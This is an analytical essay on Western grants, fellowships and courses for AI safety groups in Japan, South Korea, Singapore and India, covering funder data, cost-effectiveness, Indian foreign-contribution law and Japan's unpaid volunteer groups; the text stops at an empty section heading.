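# Western funding, fellowships and courses in the AI safety communities of Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India

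## What reaches Asia from the West, and what it could build

AI safety is research and policy work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over advanced ones. AI safety groups in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India get much of their money, teaching material and training from organisations in the United States, Britain and Australia. This support is a form of field-building, which means bringing people and organisations into a research field through courses, fellowships, conferences and grants for organisers. It may help researchers in the four countries build work that they can direct and sustain themselves, or it may mainly supply trained people to employers in California and London.

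Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) groups AI safety research into assessing risks (for example, by testing systems or estimating the risk of losing control of them), building systems that do what their designers specified, and keeping systems under control. Singapore, Japan and South Korea each have an AI safety institute (AISI), a government-backed body that evaluates AI systems or writes safety guidance.

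The AI safety field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that it had about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 were in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. The count covers staff at organisations the analyst could find through web searches, and a commenter from a Berkeley research centre objected that it misses many academics and Chinese groups. Its lists also omit the state institutes of Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

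### Why the jobs are in the Bay Area and London

A Western hub is a place where AI safety employers, funders and mentors cluster. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* names San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington as the cities with most of the field's talent. Singapore is the only Asian city among its honourable mentions. In an older count of vacancies from the discussion *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, 61 of 112 safety and policy roles were in San Francisco and 16 were in London. The other 35 included remote jobs.

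Donors help to explain the Californian half of this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations, moved to the Bay Area in February 2005, when it was called the Singularity Institute. Its announcement, quoted in Ruby's *The SF Bay Area* (2020), gave "better contact with donors" as one reason. *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, by Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, explains why they opened a shared research office in London in September 2023: it was the only city outside the Bay Area with offices of all the major AI companies, the British government had set up a safety institute, and researchers could get visas more easily than in the United States.

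Clusters of this kind attract more organisations. Even UK AISI, a British state institute, opened an office in San Francisco, and its *Announcing our San Francisco office* gave hiring as one of the reasons.

Published research is more spread out than jobs. The Emerging Technology Observatory's data page *AI safety* attributes 21% of English-language safety articles from 2019 to 2024 to authors at American organisations, 12% to authors in China and 5% to authors in Germany. The American share is 11,829 articles, far more than a workforce of 1,100 could plausibly write, so the Observatory must define the field much more broadly. By that definition, a good deal of safety research already happens outside the hubs, but specialist employers, and the people who fund and train newcomers for them, are harder to find there.

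### Four channels

Western support reaches Asia as grants, courses, fellowships and translated material.

A grant pays for a person's time, a group's running costs or an event, and the money often passes through an intermediary. In regranting, a funder gives one sum to an intermediary, which divides it among smaller recipients. A fiscal sponsor is a registered organisation that receives and administers grants for a project without a suitable legal entity. Both arrangements matter where foreign money is hard to accept. Koskinen (2026), in *Case for Funding AI Safety in Japan*, reports that visa, tax or banking obstacles prevent some people in Japan from accepting foreign grants. Koskinen directs the volunteer group AI Safety Tokyo and acknowledges being an interested party.

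A course supplies a curriculum and usually someone to lead the discussion. Participants may meet online with strangers from many countries or take the course in a local cohort, a group in one city or country. Local cohorts often use a curriculum from elsewhere, such as the programming exercises in machine learning and technical AI safety from ARENA, the London-based Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator. Organisers disagree about whether a local course is worth running when a good online one exists.

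A fellowship pairs a participant with an experienced researcher for weeks or months and normally pays a stipend. MATS, one of the best-known, offered a 12-week program in summer 2026 in Berkeley, in London or remotely, depending on the mentor's preference. Fellows were to receive $15,000, another $12,000 for computing, and housing, meals and travel.

Translation brings essays and course readings to people who do not read English easily. According to Koskinen, many Japanese decision-makers are willing to learn about AI but have too little material in Japanese.

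Of the four, only grants can pay a salary for long. Fellowships pay for a few months, and courses and translations provide no income. A country can therefore receive a lot of training and still have no jobs for the people who complete it. Koskinen describes a similar problem in Japan, where people who had completed MATS, ARENA or similar programmes left the field because they could not get funding.

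### From a first course to a first post

Yuki, an invented participant, is a software engineer in Osaka. She reads a translated essay about loss of control over AI and signs up for an online course that meets one evening a week, so she can keep her job. When the course ends, she would lose little by stopping, but she could also stay involved by joining a volunteer group nearby. She is unlikely to move abroad yet, since employers there have little reason to hire her.

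Next she wants to do a research project. She needs a problem small enough to finish and someone to tell her when she goes wrong. If a researcher in Japan can supervise her, she stays, perhaps on a small grant. Otherwise she looks abroad. MATS prefers fellows to attend in person but is open to remote participation, so she might still remain in Osaka. If she goes to Berkeley, she comes home after 12 weeks, but her mentor, her references and most of her professional contacts are in California, which gives her a reason to move before anyone has offered her a job. If she finds no mentor, or cannot leave work for three months, she may stop here.

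The third decision is about a paid post, and these are scarce even in the hubs. Fox and colleagues wrote that many strong graduates of MATS and of relevant PhD programmes struggled to find safety jobs because organisations had few to offer. In Japan, Yuki could apply for a research grant instead. Koskinen says that most grants awarded have covered only six to 12 months, and that some researchers found this too insecure compared with a job at an ordinary company. Moving abroad can also take years. A contributor to *How important is it to immigrate to USA to impact on* was considering five more years of unrelated medical work to secure American permanent residency, because remote safety jobs seemed so hard to get.

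### Four outcomes

Yuki may take a research post in Japan, move to a Western hub, work from Osaka for an organisation in California or London, or leave the field. Some people do unpaid safety research for a long time without reaching any of these outcomes. Koskinen counts about 35 researchers at one Tokyo group, Shiba AI Lab, which has almost no budget. Local research without paid posts can continue only as long as people have savings or spare evenings.

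People usually judge Western support by whether it builds an independent local research agenda or recruits for hubs in the West. An agenda is independent and local when people working in the country choose the research questions and have the mentors and income to continue the work there.

Remote work fits neither description. Yuki would still live in Osaka and might help at the local group, but an employer abroad would decide what she studies and could end the arrangement at short notice. Researchers would count her as a local success if they surveyed where graduates live, but as a recruit if they surveyed who employs them.

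People who leave the field are easy to miss. If ten people finish a course, one moves to London and nine return to their old jobs, someone who traced only the working researchers would report a brain drain, even though the field lost more people to their old jobs than to London. Fellowship totals can also hide where alumni work. MATS, for example, says that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, but that figure counts researchers in Seoul and Berkeley together.

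Some departures may do harm. *Thoughts about AI safety field-building in LMIC*, a Brazilian organiser's 2023 piece on low- and middle-income countries, mentions people who took safety arguments seriously, emigrated for fellowships and ended up in capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. The evidence is a few anecdotes, and the organiser concedes that the line between safety and capabilities is often unclear.

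### Does it matter where the research happens?

Much technical safety research addresses a global problem. A method for detecting when a language model deceives its users should work as well in Osaka as in Oakland. If Yuki gets more done in Berkeley, among people who can correct her the same day, everyone benefits from her move, including Japan. A commenter in *Most EAs should probably not be living in high cost of*, a July 2026 debate among effective altruists (a movement with close ties to AI safety), argued that living somewhere cheap can at most save a person's expenses, while moving to the centre of their field might multiply their earnings or impact by ten or more. The tenfold gain is an assumption in a toy model, and nobody in the debate measured it.

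*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* grants that concentrating researchers in hubs may have large benefits. But it points out that mid-career people often cannot move, so a field that hires mainly in hubs loses them. That loss matters even to someone who cares only about total research output. The essay adds that researchers who all live near one another may fall into groupthink.

Others start from what foreign programmes cannot bring. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, by a practitioner in Ibadan, Nigeria, observes that the field's main texts come from Oxford and Berkeley and that its conferences take place in San Francisco and London. Chinasa Okolo made a similar complaint about Western perspectives when opening a webinar at the American think tank Brookings (2025).

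There is some direct evidence that people with local knowledge find faults that outsiders miss. Singapore AISI brought together participants from 14 countries across Asia-Pacific to test AI applications for data leaks, in English and in regional languages. They found inconsistent security behaviour and inadequate protection across languages. Local institutions can also do work that a visiting fellow could hardly arrange. According to a description quoted in *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, a 2026 essay by an engineer at a Tokyo AI governance company, every six months South Korea's state institute evaluates the models that Korean teams build in a national competition.

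Some people think location can affect global risk too. In *AI risk hub in Singapore*, Daniel Kokotajlo tentatively guessed that a thriving hub there would cut AI risk by 16%. That number is more precise than a guess can support, but Kokotajlo was concerned with risk to the whole world and still thought the location made a difference.

The testing results support local groups most strongly where the work involves languages, local products or advice to a government. They give less support to, for example, a Japanese team that studies the inner workings of models, which has no obvious advantage over a Californian team. A better argument for basing that work in Japan is that many capable people will not move. Local knowledge alone also doesn't give local people control of the research agenda, because a Western company could hire testers who speak Korean or Hindi without giving them any say over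 the research.

### Five signs of local independence

The table sets out five signs that research in a country can direct and sustain itself, with the evidence that would show each.

| Sign | Evidence that would show it | What people might mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Locally chosen questions | Researchers in the country can point to projects they proposed, and to some they declined although a funder wanted them | A local topic, such as safety tests in Hindi, on a foreign employer's instructions |
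| Local mentors | People who live in the country supervise newcomers through to finished research | Teaching assistants who lead exercises from a foreign curriculum |
| Paid posts | Contracts of a year or more at a salary people can live on | A long list of volunteers and affiliates |
| More than one source of money | Accounts showing that the group would survive the loss of its largest funder | Several grants that all originate with one foundation |
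| Trained people who stay in the field and the country | The location and occupation of everyone in a cohort, two or more years later | Results from the graduates who answered a survey |

The signs depend on one another. A group with only one funder can't easily refuse that funder's questions. A second funder at home, such as a ministry, would help, though a ministry has its own preferences.

The Tokyo engineer and Koskinen disagree about whether strategy or salaries must come first. The engineer argues that Japan first needs to choose a research niche that suits it, as Singapore did with AI verification, which checks whether systems behave as claimed. Without such a choice, the engineer says, more money will change nothing. Koskinen thinks the shortage of salaries holds people back. Koskinen has the better case on retention, since a strategy will not keep an unpaid researcher in the field,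 but salaries alone would not settle who chooses the research questions.

A local office run from abroad is hard to classify. Suppose ten Singaporeans work in Singapore for a research director in Berkeley. They have paid jobs and stay in the country, and the senior ones may eventually become mentors. But their research questions and all their money still come from abroad, so a change of plan at head office could end the work. FAR.AI, a Bay Area research nonprofit, opened its first international office in Singapore in July 2026, and its press release, *FAR.AI establishes first international office in Singapore*, refers to a long-term presence in the region. The office's independence would depend on who proposes its projects and whether any of its money comes from Singapore. Even a fully dependent office pays people while they learn to run research, which a course cannot do, and some of them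 may later start their own groups.

Suppose an Indian researcher takes a job in London and supervises three students in Chennai by video call. India's headcount falls by one. If all three students finish their projects and find posts in India, the country gains more researchers than it lost. But their mentor doesn't live there, the problems she suggests will probably resemble her employer's, and most of the people she can recommend them to are in London.

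*AI Safety Hub Free Agency* proposes a more organised version, in which an experienced visitor spends three to six months starting a hub, then leaves but remains its permanent mentor. Each visitor would start three or four hubs a year, and so would have 15 to 20 to mentor after five years. One person probably couldn't mentor that many unless most of the hubs had found their own mentors by then. The same test applies to the researcher in London, whose work has produced local mentors if her former students are still in India and supervising students themselves.

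## Grants to groups in the four countries

Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes from a few American and European donors. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. On Manifund, an online platform, proposals and grants are public, and regrantors (people with a budget to give away) decide independently what to support. In 2026, BlueDot Impact, best known for its AI safety courses, began making small, fast grants to individuals and new projects.

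| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 (estimate) | Number of grants | Average grant | Expected in 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | $1.8 million | $1 billion |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | $390,000 | $30 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $26,000 | $6 million |
| BlueDot Impact | none | none | none | $4 million |

These estimates date from mid-2026, and several are guesses based on public information. Coefficient's 2025 figure covers only the grants it published. BlueDot's $4 million is the amount it plans to give, ten times the $400,000 it had already granted. Some money may be counted twice, since Coefficient is one of BlueDot's donors.

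The Long-Term Future Fund served the smallest applicants, with grants of $5,000 to $200,000 for individuals and new projects. By a rough estimate, it was giving $3 million a year before it closed. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* names a Transformative AI Fund as its replacement. The closure matters in Japan, where Koskinen found that many people seeking funding had heard only of Coefficient and the Long-Term Future Fund.

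Several funders can share a donor. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that plans four grant rounds a year, is starting with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others. A group in Seoul with grants from Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons might therefore depend on two donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, even though it has three funders.

### The grants on record

SFF recruited 12 evaluators for its 2025 round. They estimated how much good each additional dollar to each applicant would do, and Tallinn set how much to defer to each evaluator. Software combined these judgements into proposed grants, which Tallinn could adjust.

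The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a total of $34.33 million. The Singapore AI Safety Hub is the only recipient whose name indicates a location in one of the four countries. Its $336,000 is about 1% of the total.

Western organisations that work in Asia have received larger sums. Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, lists grants to two of them that Open Philanthropy recommended, in *FAR.AI* (2025) and *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025). Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) gives the size of a grant to LISA, the shared research office in London, for a comparison between hubs.

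| Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Based in one of the four countries** | | | | |
| Singapore AI Safety Hub | $336,000, including a $36,000 matching pledge | 2025 | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| **Western organisations active there** | | | | |
| FAR.AI | $6,650,000 over two years | April 2025 | Events and field-building | Good Ventures |
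| FAR.AI | $919,000, including a $719,000 matching pledge | 2025 | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| ARENA | $1,037,061 | January 2025 | Technical training programme | Good Ventures |
| **A London hub, for comparison** | | | | |
| LISA | $1,647,005 | March 2025 | General support | Open Philanthropy |

The amounts for Western organisations cover their work everywhere, and only some of that work takes place in Asia. LISA's grant was almost five times as large as the Singapore hub's. This difference is weak evidence about fairness, because the hubs may have asked for different sums and may do different amounts of work.

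General support is the most useful kind of grant for a group that wants to choose its own priorities, because the donor doesn't tie it to a project. The Singapore grant is general support, so it allows more local control. But it still comes from a single donor in Estonia, and SFF warns that some recommendations may never become grants if they are too difficult to arrange.

Matching pledges are meant to reduce this dependence. Tallinn pays the pledged amount only if the recipient raises money from other donors, and applicants who accepted part of their funding this way got a boost in the evaluation. A group with wealthy supporters nearby can accept these terms more easily than one in a city where hardly anyone gives to AI safety. FAR.AI accepted more than three-quarters of its SFF money as a matching pledge, compared with about a tenth for the Singapore hub.

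The table has no recipients based in Japan, South Korea or India. Groups in Japan do seem to receive little grant money. Koskinen reports that people close to AI Safety Tokyo submitted 20 to 25 applications in 2026, and that only tiny ones, for venue fees, succeeded. The published lists are too incomplete to show whether groups in South Korea or India received any grants.

### What the lists leave out

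Searching a grants database by country name will miss some recipients. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's database listed each grant's title, organisation, focus area, amount and date, but not its country. A search for "Korea" would have found a $240,000 grant to Against Malaria Foundation Korea, and a search for "India" would have found a $282,000 grant for public health surveys. Neither would have found a safety researcher in Seoul or Bengaluru whose project had an English name that didn't mention the country.

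Some recipients ask funders not to publish their grants. *April 2023*, a payout report for the Long-Term Future Fund (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), reports 52 such grantees, who received $1.41 million, about 12% of the $12.16 million the fund paid out in that period. The unpublished grants averaged $27,000, about what a new group or a lone researcher would seek.

Regranted money is also hard to trace. If Coefficient gives money to BlueDot and BlueDot gives $5,000 to a student in Chennai, Coefficient's database shows only a grant to BlueDot. A workshop in Seoul that FAR.AI pays for would likewise appear under FAR.AI. Donors can also follow a funder's advice without sending their money through it. In one call for work on AI risk, Open Philanthropy told applicants that more than 20 other philanthropists might fund strong proposals.

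The lists therefore show only the minimum funding that reached the four countries. They are more reliable for institutional support, since a grant large enough to run an office for several years is harder to overlook than a student's stipend.

### British government grants

Governments also fund alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. The largest foreign public programme open to researchers in the four countries has been the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute runs with money from companies, foundations and other governments. It offered between £50,000 and £1 million per project. According to the institute's *How to apply*, applications were open from 30 July to 10 September 2025.

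The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's February 2026 press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which doesn't list the countries.

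Announcements about individual winners identify some of the eight countries. The institute described one project at LawZero, a Canadian nonprofit, one at Stanford, and one by economists at Yale and MIT. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more Stanford projects, and ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* describes one in Germany. None of these six projects has a lead researcher in Japan, South Korea, Singapore or India. But they are only a tenth of the awards, and about half of the eight countries remain unidentified even if Britain is one of them, so one or more of the four may be among those.

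Applicants in at least 34 countries received nothing. This could be because of weaker proposals, unfamiliarity with what British reviewers wanted, or few applications from each country. The institute would need to publish applications and awards by country before anyone could tell these explanations apart.

The government promised a second round for summer 2026. The UK AI Security Institute has since written in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

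Payment terms can exclude a group that is formally eligible. In March 2025 the UK AI Security Institute opened another programme, the Challenge Fund, to universities and nonprofits worldwide, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. According to the institute's *Grants*, the fund pays monthly in arrears, after recipients report on their milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. A group with a one-year grant of £120,000 would have to cover about £10,000 of costs in the first month before any money arrived. A university can do that easily, but a volunteer group in Tokyo or Delhi with no reserves probably can't.

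### How a funder finds its grantees

Coefficient reportedly finds most of its grants through its own research. Its staff study a problem, identify organisations that could help, and approach them. This lets them compare many groups before committing money and spares weaker candidates the trouble of applying. But staff can approach only groups they have heard of. They may learn of a research office in London through its former colleagues at other funded organisations, its visitors from California or its papers in English, and miss a group in Osaka that does equally good work but runs its seminars in Japanese.

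Coefficient also accepts applications. *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, a listing for one of its programmes, invites individuals and organisations to propose training, events, local groups or media, including part-time projects. Applicants can apply at any time, and most decisions are made within three months. An unknown group could therefore get a grant if it hears about the programme and can write a convincing proposal in English.

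Koskinen estimates that winning a grant from a Western source might take 50 to 200 hours in total. A grant for six months of full-time work pays for about 1,000 hours, so at the upper estimate an applicant spends a fifth as long seeking the grant as doing the work it funds.

### What a small grant costs the funder

Funders have to count their own hours too. A simple way to do so is to divide a grant's impact by everything it costs:

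cost-effectiveness = impact / (grant + staff time)

Suppose that a funder's staff cost $150 an hour and take 100 hours to assess a group of any size, and that every group produces one unit of impact for each $10,000 it receives. These numbers are illustrative.

In a hypothetical example, a funder spends $15,000 of staff time on each of two grants. This adds 1% to the cost of a $1.5 million grant to a London organisation and 50% to the cost of a $30,000 grant to a group in Seoul. The London organisation produces 150 units of output and the Seoul group produces three, so both produce one unit per $10,000 granted. When staff time is included, the funder gets 0.99 units per $10,000 in London and 0.67 in Seoul.

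| Illustrative case | Grant | Assessment cost | Impact | Impact per $10,000 of total cost | How much better the small groups must be to match London |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London organisation | $1,500,000 | $15,000 | 150 | 0.99 | n/a |
| Small group in Seoul | $30,000 | $15,000 | 3 | 0.67 | 1.5 times |
| The same group, when assessment takes twice as long | $30,000 | $30,000 | 3 | 0.50 | 2 times |
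| Twenty small groups through a local regranter | $600,000 | $39,000 | 60 | 0.94 | 1.05 times |

The third case allows more time for assessment, because a distant assessor who can't read the group's publications and knows nobody who has worked with it needs longer to reach the same confidence. In the last case, the funder spends 100 hours assessing a local regranter, which then spends 30 hours on each of 20 groups at $40 an hour. The regranter's staff already know most of the applicants, and the disadvantage almost disappears.

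Lower salaries could make up for some of the extra assessment cost. Koskinen calculates that employing a safety researcher costs 1.8 to 2.3 times as much in the United States as in Japan. The calculation compares average mid-career pay in Japan with pay for entry-level safety jobs advertised abroad, and it assumes that the researchers are equally productive. If they are, the difference would be enough to overcome the 1.5-fold handicap, and perhaps the twofold one, but a researcher without a mentor nearby may well get less done.

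The formula overstates the case for small grants if a funder can't hire enough good assessors. Coefficient has about 70 staff for AI safety and gave about $400 million in 2025, which is $5.7 million per person, or around $3,000 per working hour. If assessors' time were the limit on its giving, spending 100 hours on a $30,000 application could delay about $300,000 of other grants. The true figure is probably lower, since not all staff assess grants and an extra hour may add less than an average one. Even so, this helps explain why a funder that expects to give $1 billion might avoid small applications.

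Manifund, with one staff member, made slightly more grants than Coefficient in 2025 because regrantors, who aren't counted as staff, make many of its decisions. Regrantors who all lived in Berkeley would probably fund people they know there, but a platform of this kind with some regrantors in Seoul, Singapore or Bengaluru could reach groups that Coefficient's staff would never meet.

### Reasons for caution

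Apart from saving staff time, another reason to hesitate is that in a country with one small AI safety group, that group represents the whole field to officials, journalists and professors. If it is careless or alarmist, those people may be unwilling to listen to a better group a few years later. A bad grant in London does less damage of this kind because people there can compare many organisations.

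Rapid growth has risks. Koskinen estimates that another $2.1 million would raise the number of paid full-time workers in Japan's non-government groups from 2.5 to 44 in 2027. Even a funder who thinks well of everyone involved could doubt that groups with almost no paid managers could absorb so many employees in a year. When such money runs out, people who left secure jobs to take it may be worse off than if they had never received a grant.

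These reasons justify starting with a small grant, but they are weak reasons for giving nothing. A group without money can't build the record that a cautious funder wants to see. Funders usually solve this by making a small grant quickly, then a larger one if the work goes well. The Long-Term Future Fund was able to make such first grants. Bergal and colleagues reported a median response time of 29 days and an acceptance rate of 37%. Its successor and BlueDot may take over this role, but a first grant helps little if nobody is willing to make the second.

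### Getting the money across the border

Of the four countries, India is the one where a funder and a group that have agreed on a grant will find it hardest to pay it lawfully. Under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act of 2010, an organisation with a cultural, economic, educational, religious or social programme needs approval from the Ministry of Home Affairs before it accepts foreign donations. It can register for five years at a time, but normally only after it has existed for three years and spent a minimum sum on its activities. A younger group can ask for prior permission to receive a specific amount from a named donor for a stated purpose.

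Parliament tightened the Act in 2020. Organisations may no longer pass foreign contributions to anyone else, even another registered body. They may spend at most 20% of this money on administration, down from 50%, and must receive it through an account at a State Bank of India branch in New Delhi. The Supreme Court upheld the main changes in 2022. The ministry has since revised the detailed rules, so funders need to check the current ones before promising money.

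India's ban on transfers rules out the simplest solution to the staff-time problem, which is a nonprofit that applies to foreign funders on behalf of the whole community. Koskinen wants to set one up in Japan. If 20 people each apply to five funders, they write 100 applications. If they each apply once to the nonprofit, which then applies to the five funders, the total is 25. In India, such a nonprofit could not lawfully distribute the foreign donations it raised. It would need Indian donors or have to employ the researchers itself.

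Many projects in SFF's 2025 round used a fiscal sponsor, which can satisfy a donor that gives only to registered charities. Ashgro, an American sponsor, is listed as the recipient for seven entries and for half of another. The Singapore hub's money goes to Impact Academy Limited.

Money that an American sponsor sends to a group in Bengaluru is still a foreign contribution under Indian law. A registered Indian organisation could instead take on the project as its own and employ the people working on it, but it would then be legally responsible for the project and could end it. The cap on administrative spending might also cause trouble for a field-building group, whose largest expense is often an organiser's salary.

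Japan's obstacles are different, and a local intermediary could remove more of them. It could accept a foreign transfer that an individual's bank refuses, or employ a researcher who can't handle the tax on a foreign grant. A researcher whose visa doesn't allow the work would still need one that does.

Paying individuals avoids some of these difficulties. The Indian Act treats commercial fees for services differently from donations and makes allowances for scholarships and stipends. A foreign organisation can therefore often pay an Indian researcher as a contractor or fellow, but someone who uses the money to run courses for others may still need permission.

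A grant to one person can pay for six months of research and perhaps lead to a first paper, but it can't easily pay for a colleague or keep an office open for the next cohort. In India, contracting is the funding route with the fewest legal obstacles, but it gives researchers the least say over their questions because the client decides what they work on.

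## Japan: volunteer groups without salaries and a conference that moved to Oxford

AI safety groups in Japan depend almost entirely on volunteers. People interested in the subject began meeting there in 2018, and the meetings became regular after AI Safety Tokyo started in January 2023. Other groups for education, policy and research followed. Koskinen counts about 80 AI safety events in Japan over the past year, but hardly any of the organisers or researchers receive a salary for this work.

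### The groups and their money

The table gives Koskinen's 2026 figures for each group outside government.

| Group | People | Money | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiba AI Lab | About 35 researchers | Almost none | Technical research |
| Independent researchers | About 25 | Almost none | Technical and governance research |
| AI Safety Tokyo | 6 board members | Almost none | Monthly seminars, governance work, conferences |
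| AI Alignment Network | 6 board members | Almost none | Monthly panel talks |
| AGI Hub | 4 board members | $1,250 a month for one employee | Raising public awareness |
| TARA Tokyo, a local cohort | 3 part-time teaching assistants | Half a full-time post | Teaching the ARENA curriculum |
| Other groups | About 25 part-time volunteers | Almost none | Student chapters, hackathons, translation, events |

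These add up to just over 100 roles, but probably fewer people. For example, the Tokyo engineer who wrote *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital* does research with Shiba AI Lab and teaches the ARENA curriculum, on top of a job at a startup.

Only AGI Hub and TARA Tokyo have regular money for staff. AGI Hub's $1,250 a month comes to $15,000 a year. Koskinen thinks it costs four times that to employ a mid-career researcher, so the post is either part-time or badly paid.

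Some of the unpaid work seems good. Shiba AI Lab has presented research at ICML and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences. Koskinen doesn't say whether these were papers at the main conferences or at their workshops, which are easier to get into.

The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) is a nonprofit with its own research agenda. *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (Takahashi, 2024) reported that it had five directors and about 100 active members in its online workspace. Takahashi chairs the network, teaches at Keio University and leads a laboratory at RIKEN, a national research institute. The other directors also had jobs elsewhere, including at the University of Tokyo and at Araya, an AI and neuroscience company. ALIGN therefore relied on Japanese employers to support its directors, although those employers were not paying for AI safety as such.

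One of ALIGN's projects used singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, to find out when a language model learns structure in its training data. Another examined whether a society of humans, present-day AI and superintelligent AI could reach a stable state. ALIGN's members chose these questions themselves, based on a broad view of alignment that covers whole societies as well as single models. Judged by the five signs of local independence, the network did well on questions and mentors but badly on paid posts.

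In June 2024, Takahashi hoped to make alignment a normal part of public discussion, research and policy in Japan within 18 months. Two years later, Koskinen still listed low awareness among the community's four main problems, and said that politicians and the public had hardly heard of the most serious risks.

Noeon Research, an AI company, has supported the volunteers. AI Safety Tokyo's *自己紹介* (self-introduction) lists two Noeon employees, Blaine William Rogers and Kaitlan Melone, among the group's members. Rogers and Melone later hosted one of the Tokyo conferences, and Noeon sponsored another.

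### What $2.1 million would buy

Koskinen spent about 120 hours collecting financial information and grant applications from Japanese groups and independent researchers. His spreadsheet is public, and several people who know different parts of the community helped refine it. The $2.1 million funding gap is the difference between the budgets the groups expect and the budgets at which he thinks they would be most effective in 2027. The money would pay for about 35 researchers and 10 other staff, which accounts for the projected rise from 2.5 paid full-time posts to 44.

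The $2.1 million looks slightly too small for the plan. It comes to about $50,600 for each of the 41.5 added posts, but Koskinen estimates that an employee costs $60,000. At that price the posts would cost $2.49 million, before any spending on offices, events or computing. The groups' existing budgets are far too small to cover the difference.

There are two likely explanations. The groups may intend to pay less than the average. After employer's costs, $50,600 leaves a salary of about $33,700, compared with the $40,000 that Koskinen gives for a mid-career researcher in Japan. Or they may expect to hire people gradually during 2027, since someone who works for ten months of the year costs $50,000. In that case, a funder who agreed to pay $2.1 million should expect a larger request for 2028. Employing 44 people for a full year would cost $2.64 million, or $3.3 million if the groups then grew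 by 25%, as Koskinen hopes.

Koskinen also sets a minimum of $426,000, which would fund about seven posts and relieve the worst administrative bottlenecks. If he could raise only that much, he would probably change the plan, partly because such a small sum would suggest that little more was coming after 2027.

If he couldn't raise the full amount, he would first cut the two research grants, since he thinks Japan would gain more from a mixture of approaches than from one large bet on research. He also believes the first few employees at any organisation add the most. That's a reasonable order of priorities for a community that can't keep up with its own administration. But a partly funded plan would pay organisers before researchers, and Japan could end up with better-run groups whose members still do their research in the evenings.

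Koskinen's comparison with American salaries mostly holds up. He adds 50% in employer costs to a Japanese salary of $40,000, which makes $60,000. For entry-level research jobs abroad, he adds 30% to salaries of $80,000 to $110,000, which makes about $104,000 to $143,000. A researcher abroad therefore costs 1.7 to 2.4 times as much, close to his published range of 1.8 to 2.3. Some of Japan's cost advantage comes from a weak yen. He converts ¥6.5 million to $40,000, a rate of about ¥163 to the dollar. At ¥130, the Japanese researcher would cost $75,000, and the ratio would fall to between 1.4 and 1.9.

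An average Japanese salary is less certain to keep the people the groups want. Koskinen mentions well-paid startups as one alternative to insecure research grants, and someone who can build tests for language models can probably earn more than ¥6.5 million at such a startup.

No funder appears to have answered Koskinen in public. The only published reply seems to be the Tokyo engineer's, *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, from August 2026. The engineer calls for a strategy first, and also doubts that pay and low living costs would persuade a talented researcher to move to Japan without a clear career path there.

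The doubt about careers is a fair objection to hiring people from abroad on one-year funding, but it matters less for the people on Koskinen's list, who already live in Japan and work unpaid. The groups may also have more of a strategy than the engineer acknowledges. Singular learning theory is a Japanese speciality that also interests safety researchers elsewhere, and ALIGN was already working on it in 2024.

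### Why applications fail

All of the 20 to 25 applications that people close to Koskinen made in 2026 failed, apart from small requests for venue fees. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this. If each application had a 37% chance of success, which is the Long-Term Future Fund's acceptance rate, and the results were independent, 20 applications would all fail about once in 10,000 times. Even if each had a 10% chance, all 20 would fail only about one time in eight.

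So the applications probably either had a very low chance of success or failed for a shared reason. Funders may have had less money for small groups, the proposals may have had similar weaknesses, or several funders may have had the same doubts about Japan. A list of the sums requested, the funders approached and their reasons for refusing would help distinguish these explanations.

Koskinen asked people what stops them from applying or makes their applications fail, and ranks the five most common answers. The first is time, since applying for a Western grant may take 50 to 200 hours, which interrupts a lone researcher's work for months. The second is poor odds, since applicants may have to write ten or more proposals just to learn whether anyone is interested. These figures imply five to 20 hours per proposal. The volunteers may therefore have spent 100 to 500 hours on their 2026 applications,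 which secured the hire of some rooms.

The third reason is that people don't know where to apply, and some have never heard that foreign funding exists. Fourth, some plans are too vague, often because a volunteer who wants to go full-time hasn't had time to work out the details. Fifth, visa, tax and banking obstacles are hard to get round because Japan has had no local organisation that could receive the money instead.

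This ranking comes from applicants, and funders might put vague plans first, since rejected applicants are not the best judges of their own proposals. First-time applicants in Leeds or Ohio would also face the problems of time and poor odds. The obstacles that set Japan apart are language, unfamiliarity with foreign funders and the lack of a local recipient, and a local organisation could help with all three.

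### One applicant for the whole community

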